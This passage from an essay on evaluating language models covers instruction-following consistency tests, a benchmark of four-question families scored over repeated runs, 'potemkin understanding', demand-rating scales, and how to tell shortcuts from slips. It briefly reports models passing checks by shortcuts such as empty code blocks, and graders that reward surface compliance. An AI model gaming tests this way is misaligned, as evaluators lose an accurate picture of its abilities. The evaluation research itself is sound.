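In a pilot experiment that gives cleaner evidence, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied only the number (from 50 to 800 in steps of ten) and whether it was a minimum, a maximum or an approximate target. They gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to Qwen3 8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail. Any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the model can't have failed because the task got harder.

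Many of these failures seem to be slips. Small Qwen3 models beat Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score when they had three attempts at each prompt and a program picked out any answer that passed. Qwen3 8B also predicted its own success poorly. Its stated confidence ranked a prompt it would follow above one it wouldn't only 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before it began to answer did so 76% of the time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that output should be only one part of the evidence for a mental ability, since very different systems can produce the same output. The classifier is a small example of what other evidence might look like, though it predicts success without explaining it.

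Like IFEval, IFEval++ doesn't grade content, so a blog post of 400 meaningless words passes every rephrasing of the prompt. Even the system that outputs "AAA" for every prompt would be perfectly consistent across rephrasings, because the requirements stay the same. Consistency is evidence of understanding only if some of the changes to the prompt require a different answer.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

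*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that people find easy. Its benchmark has 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family share the same underlying task but differ in names, layouts or other details, which often changes the answer. More than half of the families involve images. One question, for example, asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

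Each model answered every question six times. If it got question *j* right *cⱼ* times, the family's score is the chance that four runs of each question, drawn at random from the six, are all correct:

$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

One wrong answer among the 24 cuts this score to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of that question's six runs leave out the wrong one.

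| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right and averaged 85.8% when every answer had to be right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several leading models had got wrong, so these results don't show everyday error rates. Nearly all of the 18 models they tested came out in the months after they finished writing the questions.

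Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they solve practically every family at least once in 16 tries. That standard is generous, because a system that tossed a coin between two possible answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 16 tries.

The pattern of failures is better evidence. When one of the top 12 models got a question in a family wrong, it usually got the other three right on all six runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three drew only 11 in total. Models that didn't know how to do the task would have failed all four, so something about that one question must have misled them.

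A language model classified the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. The questions closest to instruction following, such as obeying a ban or a format, are in the mathematical and rule-following group, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%. Wrong answers on the benchmark are therefore better evidence of weak vision than of misunderstood requests.

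People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people tried the first question in each family without calculators or other tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the families kept for the final benchmark. That is below the top models' accuracy on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped any family whose first question fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. They didn't measure whether a person could get 16 answers right in a row. Presumably many couldn't, and nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand everyday objects such as coffee mugs.

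### Explaining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption is reasonable for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. A small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, is therefore enough to test a person, as long as nobody with a misconception can answer all of them correctly.

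If a model misunderstands a concept in a way no person does, it can pass the keystone without grasping the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in the Potemkin legend. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said the word didn't rhyme.

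Seven models, tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55, on a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing.

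In a second experiment, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to identify which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%. This kind of inconsistency was therefore far from universal even then, and all the models are now old.

A more basic weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks. Their argument depends on people who can explain a concept also being able to apply it, which they support with selected examples. In Kelly and colleagues' study, three out of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. All of them could surely have explained what a capital letter is, but by the potemkin standard they would count as not understanding the concept.

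Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. But that is a hard standard, since a model that is right on 93% of examples would get all ten right less than half the time.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on falsified definitions, and every model accepted 69 of them. One definition of a standby component omitted the phrase "in a primary element", so it no longer specified where a failure must occur to activate the standby. Two reasoning models accepted some false definitions that a model without reasoning rejected, perhaps because they had learned enough about the subject to fill in the missing words, as an experienced engineer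 might.

### What each task demands

A pass or failure is easier to interpret if the tester knows which abilities the task called for. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating a test item's demands from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other features that make an item harder. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

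A language model applied the scales to 16,108 items from existing benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items, plotted how each model's success changed as each demand rose, and used the plots to find its level of ability on every scale. Suppose a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a new item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The tester can predict that the system will probably fail, because the item needs level 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. A program trained on such ratings predicted success on single items better than programs that worked from the item's text, especially for kinds of task it hadn't seen. A single average score can't be used this way because it doesn't distinguish the easy items from the hard ones.

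Volume, one of the two extra scales, is directly relevant to tests that combine many requirements. A test of ten simple sums that must all be right is much harder to pass than a test of one, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call this amalgamation and warn that it makes systems look less able than they are. The warning also applies to a task with twelve simple requirements, although fitting requirements together takes a skill that doing separate sums does not.

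The other extra scale, atypicality, rates how unusual an item is. A system that succeeds on common items and fails on unusual ones with the same demands may be relying on memory. Neither scale corrects for a bad grader, though, so if the grader rewards surface compliance, that is what the method will accurately predict.

### Shortcuts and slips

A score can be misleading about whether a system understood a request, because the system can pass by using a shortcut, as with the empty code blocks in Vasileva's test, or fail even though it understood.

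In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The same habit would have produced a passing answer on the original puzzle. Models also failed after reasoning correctly. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, it worked out the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer. The study of software terms likewise found cases where a model identified the flaw in a definition while reasoning but still accepted the definition. Some failures involve no answer. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

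People can make the first kind of error too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

Several designs help a tester tell shortcuts and slips from understanding or the lack of it.

| Design | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt | a slip, which usually disappears on other tries |
| Reword the prompt | success that depends on familiar wording |
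| Change a detail that changes the right answer | an answer that ignores the detail |
| Ask for an explanation, then a use | a definition the system can recite but not apply |
| Ask the system to grade its own answer | a mistake it can recognize but didn't avoid |
| Add requirements its answer already met (SustainScore) | a solution that fails for no good reason |
| Compare partial with full compliance | a near miss |
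| Set an impossible task | whether the system notices |
| Report the error and allow another try | a failure the system can repair |
| Measure learning on new tasks, as Chollet wants | skill that came ready-made |

Changing a detail is the most useful of these for detecting shortcuts, because it makes a stored or habitual answer wrong. It also works for open-ended requests. If the vegetarian guest becomes a guest with a nut allergy, the menu should change in the right places, and a person can check that without an answer key. Repetition is the most useful for detecting slips, but slips don't explain every failure. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs.

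The main obstacle is the work of producing and grading enough answers. IFEval++ requires ten times as many answers as IFEval, and *Humanity's First Exam* requires 24 for each family. This is practical for short answers that a program or a model can grade, but much less so when each answer takes an agent a week to produce or an expert an hour to read.
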